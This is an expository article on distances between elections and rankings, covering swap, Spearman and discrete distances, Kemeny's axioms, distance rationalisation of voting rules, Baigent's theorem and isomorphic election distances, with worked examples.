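# Distance measures between elections, and how the choice among them changes what counts as similar

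## Rankings, elections and what a distance between them must do

In social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions, an election is a set of candidates and a collection of voters who each rank all the candidates from best to worst. Many authors call this a preference profile. Each voter's ranking is called a vote. Below, m is the number of candidates, n is the number of voters, and "a b c" is the vote that ranks a first, b second and c third. There are m! possible votes: 6 for three candidates, 24 for four and more than 3.6 million for ten.

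A distance between elections is a number that measures how different two elections are. Faliszewski, Skowron and colleagues (2026), in *How Similar Are Two Elections?*, mention using distances to check whether a real election resembles those generated by a given probability model, and to compare two such models. Szufa, Boehmer and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing a Map of Elections*, use distances to draw maps in which each election is a point and similar elections lie close together. The results depend on which distance one picks. Boehmer, Faliszewski and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Distance Measures Among Elections*, compared six distances, using one of them, an extension of the swap distance between two votes, as the standard for judging the other five.

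### Three distances between two votes

The discrete distance between two votes u and v over the same candidates is 0 if the votes are identical and 1 otherwise.

The swap distance, which statisticians call the Kendall tau distance, is the number of pairs of candidates that votes u and v rank in opposite order. It equals the smallest number of swaps of neighbouring candidates that turn u into v. Each swap reverses exactly one pair, so at least that many swaps are needed. That many swaps are enough because, as long as the votes differ, some two neighbours in u are in the opposite order in v, and swapping them lowers the count by one.

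The Spearman distance, or footrule, is the sum, over all candidates, of the number of places between a candidate's positions in u and v. Sen (2011) traces it to a 1906 work by the psychologist Charles Spearman.

The votes u = a b c d and v = d b c a differ, so their discrete distance is 1. Candidates a and d trade first and last place, which reverses every pair that contains either of them. Only b and c keep their order, so five of the six pairs are reversed and the swap distance is 5. For the Spearman distance, a and d each move three places while b and c stay put, which gives 3 + 0 + 0 + 3 = 6.

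The swap distance is closely tied to a familiar statistic. In 1938 the statistician Maurice Kendall proposed a coefficient for the relationship between two rankings of the same objects. The abstract of Kendall (1938), *A new measure of rank correlation*, describes it as easy to calculate and natural to interpret. Kendall was not the first to think of it: according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Kendall tau metric*, G. T. Fechner and others had discussed the measure around 1900, and Kendall rediscovered it independently. The coefficient, tau, is the number of pairs on which the rankings agree minus the number on which they disagree, divided by the number of all pairs. If d is the swap distance, there are m(m−1)/2 pairs in all, d of them in disagreement, and so

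tau = 1 − 4d / (m(m−1)).

Tau is 1 for identical votes and −1 for exactly reversed votes. For the example above, tau = 1 − 20/12 = −2/3. Tau decreases linearly with d, so for a fixed number of candidates the coefficient and the swap distance differ only in scale and always rank pairs of votes by similarity in the same order.

The swap and Spearman distances do not enjoy such an agreement. The table compares the vote a b c d with five others.

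| Vote compared with a b c d | Discrete | Swap | Spearman | tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b a c d | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2/3 |
| a b d c | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2/3 |
| c d a b | 1 | 4 | 8 | −1/3 |
| d b c a | 1 | 5 | 6 | −2/3 |
| d c b a | 1 | 6 | 8 | −1 |

The ranking c d a b is closer to a b c d than d b c a is by the swap distance, but farther by the Spearman distance. In c d a b, every candidate has moved two places, but a is still ahead of b and c is still ahead of d. In d b c a, only a and d have moved, but exchanging them has reversed five of the six pairs. Both results are valid, because the swap distance measures disagreement about comparisons while the Spearman distance measures displacement, and these can rank the same elections differently even with only four candidates.

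They also differ in which votes they place farthest apart. The swap distance reaches its maximum, m(m−1)/2, only when one vote is the exact reverse of the other; for eight candidates, this is 28. The maximum Spearman distance is m²/2, rounded down if m is odd. Hadjicostas and Monico (2015) recall in *A new inequality related to the Diaconis-Graham inequalities* that, when m is even, a vote attains this maximum whenever its bottom half contains all the candidates from the top half of the other vote, in any order. Four of the 24 votes over four candidates, including c d a b, are therefore at the full Spearman distance of 8 from a b c d.

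### How far the two can drift apart

There is a limit to this divergence. Diaconis and Graham (1977), who treated Spearman's measure as a metric on rankings, proved that for any two votes

swap distance ≤ Spearman distance ≤ 2 × swap distance.

The right-hand part holds because a swap of neighbours moves two candidates by one place each, so it can add at most 2 to the total displacement, and the swap distance is the number of such swaps needed. Hadjicostas and Monico state in a talk abstract, *A re‐examination of the Diaconis‐Graham inequality on the symmetric group*, that the Spearman distance is double the swap distance precisely when no three candidates appear in fully reversed order. The vote c d a b meets this condition, with a Spearman distance of 8 and a swap distance of 4, but d b c a does not, because a, b and d appear as d, b, a. For four candidates, 14 of the 24 votes satisfy the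 condition.

Diaconis and Graham needed a longer proof for the left-hand part, and they proved a stronger result. They showed that the swap distance plus the exchange count is at most the Spearman distance, where the exchange count is the smallest number of exchanges of any two candidates, neighbours or not, that turns one vote into the other. For example, a single exchange of a and d turns a b c d into d b c a. The swap distance is 5, the exchange count is 1 and the Spearman distance is 6, so the two sides are equal. Two different votes need at least one exchange, so the Spearman distance between them is strictly larger than the swap distance.

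So two votes that are very close by one measure cannot be very far apart by the other. But a factor of two is large enough to change which of two votes is nearer, as the table shows, so the inequality does not guarantee that an argument relying on that order under one measure will hold under the other.

No comparable bound holds for the discrete distance. It is 1 for a single swap of neighbours and 1 for a complete reversal, so it is of little use for grading disagreement. Like the other two distances, it does not depend on where in the ranking a change happens. In the table, each distance is the same whether the top two candidates are exchanged or the bottom two.

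Whether a distance should treat all positions equally depends on its purpose. Kumar and Vassilvitskii, in *Generalized Distances between Rankings*, consider equal treatment a defect for lists of search results, where an error at the top does more harm than one at the bottom. They add weights for positions and for individual items, and show that a version of the Diaconis–Graham inequality still holds. Szufa and colleagues grant that some applications call for more attention to the top, but regard equal treatment as the natural choice for a general tool. In voting, unweighted distances count a swap at the top of a ranking the same as one at the bottom, even though only the swap at the top can change the outcome when first choices alone decide the winner.

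The swap distance between two rankings is easy to compute. Checking every pair of m candidates takes about m²/2 steps, and *Outer Diversity of Structured Domains* (2026) cites a 2010 algorithm by Chan and Pătrașcu that takes time proportional to m√(log m).

### Metrics and pseudometrics

Not every rule that assigns a number to two objects deserves the name of a distance. Mathematicians call a function d a metric if it meets four conditions for all objects x, y and z:

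- d(x, y) is never negative;
- d(x, y) = 0 exactly when x and y are the same object;
- d(x, y) = d(y, x);
- d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z), the triangle inequality.

The triangle inequality makes nearness coherent by ensuring that if x is close to y and y is close to z, then x cannot be far from z. The swap distance satisfies it because the shortest route from u to w cannot be longer than a route through v. The discrete and Spearman distances also satisfy it, and all three are metrics on votes.

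A pseudometric relaxes only the second condition. The distance from an object to itself must still be 0, but two different objects may also be at distance 0. Comparing elections often requires this, because two elections that differ only in the names of their candidates or voters should count as the same.

### When names matter and when they must not

Suppose that three people rank the same three candidates in spring and again in autumn. In spring all three vote a b c, and in autumn all three vote c b a. Each voter has reversed every comparison between candidates, so a sensible distance between the two elections should be as large as possible. This reasoning depends on names, because it matches each voter and each candidate in spring with the same one in autumn. Faliszewski and colleagues start from an older line of work in which both elections have the same candidates and the same voters.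 One can then extend a distance between votes to whole elections by adding up the distances between each voter's two votes.

Two elections may have unrelated candidates and voters. For example, the dataset behind *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) includes elections derived from Formula 1 races, the Tour de France, Spotify charts and university rankings, and no racing driver corresponds to a particular university. Candidates and voters also have no natural counterparts when elections are drawn at random from a probability model (a "statistical culture"), because their labels are random. In such cases, "everyone votes a b c" and "everyone votes c b a" describe the same structure, complete agreement, so the distance between them should be 0.

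A distance between elections is anonymous if reordering the voters in either election doesn't change it, and neutral if renaming the candidates in either election doesn't. Szufa and colleagues require both properties for their maps.

An anonymous and neutral distance between elections can be a pseudometric but never a metric, because it assigns distance 0 to some pairs of different elections. Two elections are isomorphic if renaming the candidates and reordering the voters makes them identical. Under an anonymous and neutral distance, these changes do not affect how far apart the two elections are. Since identical elections are at distance 0, isomorphic elections must be at distance 0 too, even if they differ in candidate names or voter order.

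Such a distance ignores the names of candidates and voters, so it can tell apart far fewer elections than there are ways to fill in the rankings. Three voters can rank three candidates in 6³ = 216 ways, but Boehmer and colleagues count only 10 different elections once names are ignored. For four candidates and five voters, nearly 8 million combinations reduce to 4,095.

A stricter requirement is that the distance be 0 for isomorphic elections and for no others. Faliszewski and colleagues design their distances to meet this requirement, but acknowledge that distances that only guarantee 0 for isomorphic elections have also been useful. A distance of this looser kind may also be 0 for elections whose votes no renaming can make identical. The proposed distances differ in large part in how often this happens and how much it matters.

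If a distance between elections is built from a distance between votes, the distance between votes should also stay the same when the candidates are renamed in the same way in both votes. The discrete, swap and Spearman distances meet this condition, because renaming changes neither how many pairs of candidates the two votes order differently nor how far each candidate has moved. Kumar and Vassilvitskii's position weights preserve this property, but their item weights do not, because an item with a special weight is no longer interchangeable with the rest.

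Some comparisons call for anonymity without neutrality. When two successive elections use secret ballots and have the same candidates, nobody can link a ballot in one to a ballot in the other, but the candidates can still be matched.

### Two small elections

Boehmer and colleagues illustrate their definitions using two elections, E and E', each with three candidates and three voters.

| Voter | E | E' |
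|---|---|---|
| 1 | a b c | x y z |
| 2 | b c a | x y z |
| 3 | b a c | y x z |

The candidates in E and E' have different letters because nothing in the data links a to x rather than to y or z. Nothing links the first voter of E to the first voter of E' either. There are 6 ways to pair the candidates and 6 ways to pair the voters, so there are 36 ways to match the two elections.

In each election, one candidate (b in E, x in E') comes first in two votes and second in the remaining one. The elections are not isomorphic, though, because the three votes in E are all different, while E' contains the same vote twice, and no renaming can create or remove a repetition. The last places also differ, since all three voters in E' rank z last, whereas in E the second voter ranks a below c. Any distance that meets the stricter demand must assign this pair a positive value.

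### The four compass elections

A distance of 2 or 20 means little without something to compare it with. In *Putting a Compass on the Map of Elections* (2021), Niclas Boehmer and colleagues introduced four reference elections for this purpose, each an extreme case of agreement or disagreement among voters.

| Election | Definition | Small example |
|---|---|---|
| Identity (ID) | All votes are the same | a b c d, four times |
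| Uniformity (UN) | Every possible vote appears equally often | a b c; a c b; b a c; b c a; c a b; c b a |
| Antagonism (AN) | Half of the voters have one ranking, the other half its reverse | a b c d, twice; d c b a, twice |
| Stratification (ST) | One half of the candidates always ranks above the other half; within this limit, every vote appears equally often | a b c d; a b d c; b a c d; b a d c |

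ID stands for perfect agreement and UN for the complete lack of it. AN models a conflict between two camps, each containing half the voters. ST divides the candidates into halves instead, and the voters agree that a and b are better than c and d, but on nothing else.

Some studies do not use the full set. *Diversity, Agreement, and Polarization in Elections* (2023) works mainly with ID, UN and AN, and *Nearly Group-Separable Elections* (2026) marks the same three on its map of elections with 8 candidates and 96 voters.

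Two of the four, UN and ST, are hard to produce exactly. ID works with any number of voters and AN with any even number. UN needs a multiple of m! voters, which is 40,320 for eight candidates, so an election with 96 voters can contain only a small fraction of the rankings. ST needs a multiple of ((m/2)!)², which is 576 for eight candidates and 14,400 for ten. Szufa's *Map of Elections* (2024) therefore approximates both. For UN it draws each vote at random with all rankings equally likely, a model called impartial culture. For ST it does the same separately within the better and the worse half of the candidates.

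A looser definition avoids the problem. Szufa and colleagues describe the compass elections by tables that record the fraction of voters who rank each candidate at each position. UN is the table in which every entry equals 1/m, whatever the votes behind it. An election with the three votes a b c, b c a and c a b therefore qualifies as UN, since each candidate comes first, second and third once. It would not qualify under the definition by votes, because half of the six possible rankings are missing.

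## Adding up differences voter by voter when names are shared

When the same voters rank the same candidates twice, the simplest way to compare the two elections is to compare each voter's two votes and add up the results. If voter i casts the vote uᵢ in the first election E and vᵢ in the second election E', and d is a distance between votes, then

D(E, E') = d(u₁, v₁) + d(u₂, v₂) + … + d(uₙ, vₙ).

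Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko, in *Distance Rationalization of Voting Rules*, call distances of this kind votewise. Computing one for n voters takes n comparisons of votes. If each comparison uses the swap distance and checks every pair of candidates, a hundred voters and ten candidates require 100 × 45 = 4,500 checks.

The meaning of D depends on d. With the discrete distance, D is the number of voters who changed their vote and is often called the Hamming distance. With the swap distance, D is the total number of swaps of neighbouring candidates needed across all votes. Hadjibeyli and Wilson (2016), in *Distance rationalization of social rules*, connect the Hamming distance with bribery, because it counts the votes that someone would have to change, and the swap total with models of voter error. For the three voters who moved from a b c in spring to c b a in autumn, the discrete sum is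 3, the swap sum is 9 and the Spearman sum is 12. These are the largest values possible with three voters and three candidates.

If d is a metric, so is D, which is 0 only when every voter casts the same vote in both elections. But D also depends on who cast which vote. Suppose one voter moves from a b c to c b a while another moves from c b a to a b c. Both elections contain the same two ballots, yet the swap sum is 6, the maximum for two voters. Elkind and colleagues still call such a distance anonymous, because reordering the voters of both elections in the same way does not change it. It is not anonymous under the stricter definition given earlier, which requires the distance to stay the same even when the voters of only one election are reordered.

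### Sum or maximum

A sum lets many small changes outweigh one large change. The alternative is to take the largest change that any single voter made, max d(uᵢ, vᵢ). The sum and the maximum can give different answers about which of two elections is nearer to a third, as this case with the swap distance shows.

| Voter | Start | P | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a b c | b a c | b c a |
| 2 | a b c | b a c | a b c |
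| 3 | a b c | b a c | a b c |
| Sum of swaps from Start | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Largest number of swaps by one voter | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Q is nearer to the starting election by the sum, but P is nearer by the maximum, because no voter in P has moved by more than one swap. The sum is always between the maximum and n times the maximum. These bounds are fairly tight with three voters but very loose with a thousand. With the discrete distance, the maximum is 1 if any vote changes at all, so the maximum is useful only with distances that measure how much two votes differ.

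Sum and maximum are the two ends of a family of measures that raise each voter's change to a power p, add the results, and take the p-th root. The larger p is, the more the distance depends on the biggest changes.

### Kemeny's axioms for the swap distance

None of this settles which distance between votes to add up. In 1959 the mathematician John Kemeny approached that question by listing properties that a distance between rankings ought to have and proving that only one distance has them all. Kemeny and Snell returned to the argument in a book of 1962. Farnoud, Milenkovic and Touri (2012), in *A Novel Distance-Based Approach to Constrained Rank Aggregation*, state the axioms for rankings without ties:

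1. d is a metric.
2. Renaming the candidates in the same way in both rankings leaves d unchanged.
3. d(u, w) = d(u, v) + d(v, w) exactly when v lies between u and w.
4. The smallest positive distance is 1.

A ranking v lies between rankings u and w if v orders every pair of candidates the same way as u, w or both. For example, b a c lies between a b c and b c a because it agrees with the first that a beats c, with the second that b beats a, and with both that b beats c.

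The swap distance is the only one that satisfies all four axioms, and three candidates are enough to see why. By the second axiom, the cost of swapping two neighbours can depend on the places they occupy but not on who they are. Let x be the cost of a swap in places one and two, and y the cost of a swap in places two and three. There are two shortest routes from a b c to its reverse:

- a b c → b a c → b c a → c b a, which costs x + y + x;
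- a b c → a c b → c a b → c b a, which costs y + x + y.

The third axiom makes distances add up along each route, because the rankings on a shortest route lie between its ends in the required sense. Both totals must equal d(a b c, c b a), so 2x + y = x + 2y and x = y. The same argument applies to any three consecutive places in a longer ranking, so any two rankings that differ by one swap of neighbours are the same distance apart, and the fourth axiom sets that distance to 1.

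The third axiom rules out both the discrete distance and the Spearman distance. The discrete distance violates it because b a c lies between a b c and b c a, yet all three rankings are at distance 1 from one another, and 1 is not 1 + 1. The Spearman distance violates it even after being halved to meet the fourth axiom. The ranking b a c lies between a b c and c b a, and its unhalved Spearman distances to them are 2 and 4, which sum to 6, but a b c and c b a are only 4 apart.

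Kemeny's original list had a fifth axiom: if two rankings differ only within a block of consecutive candidates, the distance between them does not depend on where the block is in the ranking. Differences at the top therefore count as much as the same differences at the bottom. Farnoud and colleagues proved that for rankings without ties this axiom follows from the other four, so a distance that gives more weight to the top must violate at least one of those four. They conjecture that the fifth axiom is also redundant for rankings with ties.

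Kemeny himself allowed ties, which raises the number of ways to rank three candidates from 6 to 13. A reversed pair then adds 2 to the distance, and a pair tied in only one of the two rankings adds 1. Statisticians still start from these axioms when they look for the ranking with the smallest total distance to a set of votes, as in *Accurate algorithms for identifying the median ranking* (2015) and *Kemeny median rankings with ties under constraints on the buckets* (2026).

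The theorem's case for the swap distance is only as strong as the third axiom, which comes close to assuming that disagreement is counted pair by pair. Someone who measures disagreement by how far each candidate moves in the ranking has no reason to accept that axiom. The axioms also concern only two rankings at a time, so they leave open whether to add up the voters' changes or take the largest.

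### Making swaps near the top cost more

Farnoud and colleagues illustrate the case for unequal weights with a list of the ten best cities to live in, which ranks Melbourne first, Vienna second, Toronto fourth and Calgary fifth. Exchanging Melbourne and Vienna changes the winner, while a reader may have to look closely to notice an exchange of Toronto and Calgary, yet the swap distance is 1 in both cases.

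To allow for the difference, they weaken the third axiom. Where two rankings disagree on more than one pair, it is enough that distances add up at some ranking between them, rather than at every one. They also let d be a pseudometric, so that some swaps may be free. The distances that satisfy the new axioms are exactly the weighted swap distances: each swap of neighbours has a cost that depends on its place in the ranking, and the distance is the cost of the cheapest sequence of swaps that turns one ranking into the other. If the cost starts at 1 and falls by a tenth with each place, exchanging Melbourne and Vienna costs 1 and exchanging Toronto and Calgary costs 0.9³, or about 0.73. (The paper prints 0.66, which is 0.9⁴.)

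The sequence of swaps with the lowest total weight is easy to find when weights never increase from top to bottom. One moves the candidate who should be first into first place, then the candidate who should be second into second place, and so on. For arbitrary weights, Farnoud and colleagues give a fast method whose answer is at most twice the true distance.

Kumar and Vassilvitskii also start from a weight for each swap of neighbours but combine the weights differently. For each candidate, they take the average weight per place moved. They then multiply the averages of the two candidates in each reversed pair and add up the products. Suppose a swap in the top two places has weight 1, a swap in the next two has weight 0.5, and we compare a b c with b c a. Candidate a drops two places at an average weight of 0.75, b rises one place at a weight of 1, and c rises one place at a weight of 0.5.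 The reversed pairs are a with b and a with c, so the distance is 0.75 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 1.125. The smallest total weight of any sequence of swaps between the two rankings is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, so the two methods can give different distances from the same swap weights.

Kumar and Vassilvitskii also let the penalty for swapping two items depend on how similar they are, so swapping two near-duplicate search results adds almost nothing to the distance. Applying this to elections would require deciding in advance which candidates resemble each other.

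### Reading the winner off the nearest consensus

Voting theorists have used distances between named elections mainly to define and explain voting rules. The approach, called distance rationalisation, starts from elections whose winner nobody would dispute. For any other election, one looks for the nearest election of that undisputed kind and declares its winner elected. If several are equally near, their winners tie. Elkind and colleagues work with four notions of consensus:

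- all voters submit the same ranking;
- all voters rank the same candidate first;
- more than half of the voters rank the same candidate first;
- some candidate is a Condorcet winner, meaning that for each rival, more than half of the voters prefer this candidate to that rival.

According to their catalogue, Farkas and Nitzan (1979) obtained the Borda rule this way, and Nitzan (1981) obtained plurality. Meskanen and Nurmi extended the approach to many more rules in 2008.

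Suppose three voters rank a b c and two rank b c a, and consensus means that everyone ranks the same candidate first. Putting a first everywhere means changing the two b c a votes, which takes 4 swaps because a has to climb two places in each. Putting b first everywhere means changing the three a b c votes, but this takes only 3 swaps because b has to climb one place in each. So a wins under the discrete distance, which counts changed votes, and b wins under the swap distance.

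The two distances reproduce plurality and the Borda rule. The number of votes that must change before everyone ranks a candidate first is n minus the candidate's first places, so the discrete distance elects the candidate with the most first places, as plurality does. Under the swap distance, a candidate in place j needs j − 1 swaps to reach the top. The Borda rule gives m − j points for place j, so the swaps needed in all votes together come to n(m − 1) minus the candidate's Borda score, and the candidate who needs the fewest swaps is the Borda winner. Here a, b and c have Borda scores of 6, 7 and 2, so they need 10 minus these scores, or 4, 3 and 8 swaps.

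Changing the notion of consensus also changes the rule. If everyone must agree on the full ranking, the swap distance gives the Kemeny rule, which finds the ranking with the fewest disagreements summed over all voters and elects its top candidate. If a Condorcet winner is enough, the swap distance gives the Dodgson rule, which elects the candidate who needs the fewest swaps to become a Condorcet winner. For each candidate, the table gives the distance from the same five-voter election to the nearest one where that candidate is the consensus winner.

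| Consensus | Distance | a | b | c | Elected | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same candidate first | Discrete, sum | 2 | 3 | 5 | a | Plurality |
| Same candidate first | Swap, sum | 4 | 3 | 8 | b | Borda |
| Same candidate first | Swap, maximum | 2 | 1 | 2 | b | Threshold |
| Same full ranking | Discrete, sum | 2 | 3 | 5 | a | Modal ranking |
| Same full ranking | Swap, sum | 4 | 5 | 10 | a | Kemeny |
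| Condorcet winner | Swap, sum | 0 | 1 | 4 | a | Dodgson |

Three of the five voters prefer a to b, and three prefer a to c, so a is already a Condorcet winner and needs no swaps under the Dodgson rule. For the Kemeny rule, the nearest unanimous election has every voter ranking the candidates a b c, and reaching it takes 4 swaps. The nearest one with b on top has every voter ranking them b a c, and takes 5 swaps.

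Weighting the swaps gives rules between plurality and Borda. Suppose a swap in the top two places counts as 1 and a swap in the next two counts as w. The rule is plurality at w = 0 and Borda at w = 1. Putting a first on every ballot takes a total of 2(1 + w), while putting b first still takes 3. Candidate a therefore wins if w is below 1/2, b wins if it is above, and they tie at 1/2, so the winner depends on how much more the top counts. Lerer and Nitzan showed in 1985 that, in general, weighted swap distances produce scoring rules, which give a fixed number of points for each place.

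Changing the distance does not always change the voting rule, though. When consensus requires only a common first choice, the rule depends only on the distance needed to bring a candidate to the top from each place. The Spearman distance for each such move is twice the swap distance, because the candidates who make room move as many places in total as the one who climbs. Both distances therefore yield the Borda rule. When consensus requires a common full ranking, the two distances are no longer proportional, and the Spearman distance yields Litvak's rule instead of Kemeny's.

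The two distances also differ in how they respond when a candidate gains support. If a voter with the ranking d e b c f g raises c by one place, the vote becomes d e c b f g. By the Spearman distance, the new vote is no closer than the old one to c b d e f g, which has c on top, but it is closer by 2 to d c e f g b, which has d on top. Elkind and colleagues proved that, under the swap distance, raising a candidate moves the vote towards any ranking headed by that candidate at least as much as towards any ranking headed by someone else. So, with either kind of unanimity as the consensus, a rule based on the sum of swaps never turns a winner into a loser because a voter has ranked that winner higher.

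Replacing the sum with the maximum can let a single voter outweigh many others. Suppose 99 voters rank a b c and one ranks b c a. Putting a first in every vote takes 2 swaps in total, while putting b first takes 99, so a wins under the sum. But the most swaps needed in any one vote is 2 for a and 1 for b, so b wins under the maximum. Using the maximum gives the threshold rule, which picks the candidate whose lowest position in any vote is highest.

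Replacing the sum with the maximum also fixes two problems with the Dodgson rule, which are that its winners are hard to compute and that duplicating every voter can change the result. Under the new version, a candidate's score is the number of rounds it needs to become a Condorcet winner, where each round moves it up one place in every vote that does not already rank it first. Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko (2010), in *Homogeneity and Monotonicity of Distance-Rationalizable Voting Rules*, show that replacing the sum with the maximum always approximates the original rule within a factor of n, which is a weak guarantee for large electorates.

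Comparing two given elections voter by voter is easy, but finding the nearest consensus may be hard. It is easy for the Borda rule, because one can bring a candidate to the top of each vote separately. The Kemeny rule needs a single full ranking with the smallest total distance from all the votes, and m candidates can be ranked in m! ways. Faliszewski and colleagues point out that computing Kemeny scores is hard.

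### How much a distance explains

Campbell and Nitzan proved in 1986 that some distance and consensus produce any voting rule under which every candidate can win outright in some election. The existence of such a distance therefore does not show that the rule is reasonable. The construction, as Hadjibeyli and Wilson present it, builds the rule into the distance. Two different elections are at distance 1 if one of them has a single winner who is also among the winners of the other, and at distance 2 otherwise. This distance satisfies all the conditions for a metric, but computing it requires already knowing who wins.

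Votewise distances rule out such tricks, but they also limit which voting rules can be derived. The single transferable vote repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places. Elkind and colleagues proved that no votewise distance yields this rule under any of the four notions of consensus if the distance treats candidates alike and combines the voters' changes by a sum, a maximum or anything in between. Other rules require distances that allow the electorate to change. In Hadjibeyli and Wilson's catalogue, counting the voters one must delete to reach a Condorcet winner gives Young's rule, and counting the voters one must add gives the maximin rule. *Rationalizations of Condorcet-Consistent Rules via Distances of Hamming Type* (2010) shows that an earlier attempt to derive Young's rule from a distance had produced a somewhat different rule.

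### Baigent's theorem

Distances also let us ask whether small changes in the votes lead to small changes in the result. In 1987 the economist Nick Baigent turned this idea into a condition called proximity preservation. For any three profiles x, y and z, if y is strictly closer to x than z is, then the result for y must be no farther from the result for x than the result for z is. Baigent measured the distance between two profiles by adding up the distances between each named voter's rankings in the two profiles, and he allowed any metric between rankings. He proved that no method of turning profiles into a collective ranking can preserve proximity, ignore voters' names, and return the common ranking whenever all voters agree.

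Eckert and Lane (2002), in *Anonymity, ordinal preference proximity and imposed social choices*, give a short proof of a stronger result. Let voter 1 hold the ranking p and voter 2 a different ranking q, and consider two ways in which this profile could change:

- Voter 1 adopts q and nobody else changes. The new profile is at distance d(p, q) from the old one.
- Voters 1 and 2 exchange rankings. The new profile is at distance 2d(p, q).

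The exchange leaves the collection of votes as it was, so a method that ignores names must return the same result as before. The first change is smaller than the exchange, so proximity preservation requires that it leave the result unchanged too. Hence the result stays the same whenever one voter adopts a ranking that another voter already holds. Starting from any profile that contains both p and q, the voters can switch one by one until all hold p, or until all hold q, without changing the result. The result is therefore the same whether everyone votes p or everyone votes q, for any p and q. So a method that ignores names and preserves proximity must return the same result whatever the votes.

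The conflict appears under plurality in the five-voter election above, where a beats b by three first places to two. If one voter switches from a b c to b c a, the profile moves by 2 swaps and b wins. If that voter instead exchanges votes with someone who ranks b c a, the profile moves by 4 swaps and a still wins.

The proof requires very little of the distance. Eckert and Lane object to the sum because it treats the sizes of different voters' changes of mind as comparable, much as adding up utilities does. They make the weaker assumption that one profile is farther away than another if at least one voter's change is larger and nobody's is smaller. The exchange of votes meets this condition, so the theorem still holds. The maximum does not satisfy the assumption. Under the maximum, both changes have size d(p, q), so neither profile is strictly closer and the proof cannot begin. Huang (2004),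 in *Is proximity preservation rational in social choice theory?*, suspects that similar reasoning also applies to the maximum, but offers only a sketch.

One reply is to require proximity preservation only near unanimous profiles. According to Elkind and colleagues, Nitzan showed in 1989 that this weaker requirement is compatible with anonymity and respect for unanimity. They add that when candidates are tied or nearly tied, we should expect a small change in the votes to change the winner abruptly. This seems right for any method that has to pick a winner, and it makes the theorem less alarming.

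For three or more voters, the impossibility remains even without anonymity, provided that every ranking is the result of some unanimous profile. Huang takes this as evidence that proximity preservation demands too much. The condition limits the effect of small changes, but it also prevents large changes from having a smaller effect than small ones, a requirement that ordinary continuous functions often violate. Huang proposes to compare two changes only when every voter moves less in one than in the other. The step from one voter's switch to an exchange of votes then fails, because voter 1 moves equally far in both. Duddy and Piggins (2012), in *The proximity condition*, instead require that when a profile moves closer to one person's view, the result must not move away from it. In one of their two settings, only dictatorships satisfy this condition.

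The exchange of votes also shows how much Baigent's theorem depends on voters' names. The exchange makes no difference to a method that ignores names, but the voter-by-voter sum counts it as twice as large as a real shift in opinion. If the distance ignored names too, the exchange would have size 0 and the proof would lose its main step. *Proximity Preservation in an Anonymous Framework* reformulates the condition to ignore names, but shows that it still conflicts with a very weak requirement on how pivotal changes offset one another.

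## Isomorphic distances, which ignore the names of candidates and voters

A voter-by-voter sum no longer depends on names if one first pairs up the voters and the candidates of the two elections in whatever way makes the sum smallest. Faliszewski and colleagues presented this construction at a conference in 2019 and published a longer journal version in 2025. It works with any distance d between votes, provided that the two elections have the same number of candidates and the same number of voters:

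1. Choose a candidate matching σ, which pairs each candidate of E with a different candidate of E', and rewrite the votes of E using the names from E'.
2. Choose a voter matching, which pairs each voter of E with a different voter of E'.
3. Add up the distances between the paired votes.
4. Take the smallest total over all choices in steps 1 and 2.

If wᵢ is the vote in E' that the voter matching assigns to vote vᵢ in E, then

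D(E, E') = min [ d(σ(v₁), w₁) + d(σ(v₂), w₂) + … + d(σ(vₙ), wₙ) ],

where the minimum runs over all candidate and voter matchings. Using the discrete, swap or Spearman distance for d gives the isomorphic discrete, isomorphic swap and isomorphic Spearman distances. For the three voters who moved from a b c in spring to c b a in autumn, the voter-by-voter sum of swaps was 9. The isomorphic swap distance is 0, because exchanging the names a and c makes the two elections identical.

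### The two small elections compared

Election E has the votes a b c, b c a and b a c, and E' has x y z twice and y x z once. There are six ways to match the candidates of E with those of E'. For each, the table gives the smallest total distance over the six ways to match the voters.

| a, b, c become | Discrete | Swap | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| x, y, z | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| y, x, z | 1 | 1 | 2 |
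| x, z, y | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| y, z, x | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| z, x, y | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| z, y, x | 2 | 5 | 8 |

The distance is the smallest number in each column: 1 for discrete, 1 for swap and 2 for Spearman. All three minima occur when a becomes y, b becomes x and c becomes z. E then reads y x z, x z y, x y z. Two of these votes also occur in E', and the remaining pair, x z y and x y z, differs by one swap. No matching could do better, because the elections are not isomorphic and so at least one pair of votes must differ. Two different votes are at least 1 apart by the discrete and swap distances and at least 2 by the Spearman distance.

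Boehmer and colleagues, who devised the example, give a swap distance of 2, but that is the total for the matching in the first row. The mistake is easy to make because this matching and the best one have the same total discrete distance.

### Why the triangle inequality survives

The isomorphic distances are pseudometrics. Two elections are at distance 0 if and only if they are isomorphic, because the distance is a sum of nonnegative terms, which is 0 only if the votes in every matched pair are identical.

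The triangle inequality takes more care, because each pair of elections has its own best matching. Take three elections E, F and G. Let σ be the best candidate matching from E to F, and σ' the best one from F to G. Follow a voter of E with vote u to the partner in F, with vote v, and from there to that partner's partner in G, with vote w. Then

d(σ'(σ(u)), w) ≤ d(σ'(σ(u)), σ'(v)) + d(σ'(v), w) = d(σ(u), v) + d(σ'(v), w).

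The inequality is the triangle inequality for votes, and the equality holds because renaming the candidates in the same way in both votes changes none of the three vote distances. Summing over all voters shows that the combined matching from E to G has a total distance of at most D(E, F) + D(F, G), and the best matching from E to G has a total distance no greater than that of the combined one.

Inequalities between vote distances also hold for the isomorphic distances built from them. By the Diaconis–Graham inequality, the isomorphic Spearman distance between two elections is therefore at least their isomorphic swap distance and at most twice as large, even when different matchings of candidates and voters minimize the two distances.

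### Distances that count unit steps

If two elections have an isomorphic swap distance of 20, it takes at least 20 swaps of neighbouring candidates to turn one into a copy of the other, apart from the names of candidates and voters. Boehmer and colleagues call a distance with this property intrinsic, meaning that any two elections are connected by a chain of elections in which each step has the smallest nonzero length and the lengths add up to the distance between the ends.

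For the swap distance, making the swaps one at a time gives the chain. If the distance is k, the chain has k steps, each of length at most 1. By the triangle inequality, the lengths add up to at least k, so each step has length exactly 1. The isomorphic swap distance is therefore the number of links on the shortest route through a network whose nodes are the classes of isomorphic elections and whose links join classes one swap apart. E and E' are neighbours in this network because changing b c a to b a c in E gives an election isomorphic to E'.

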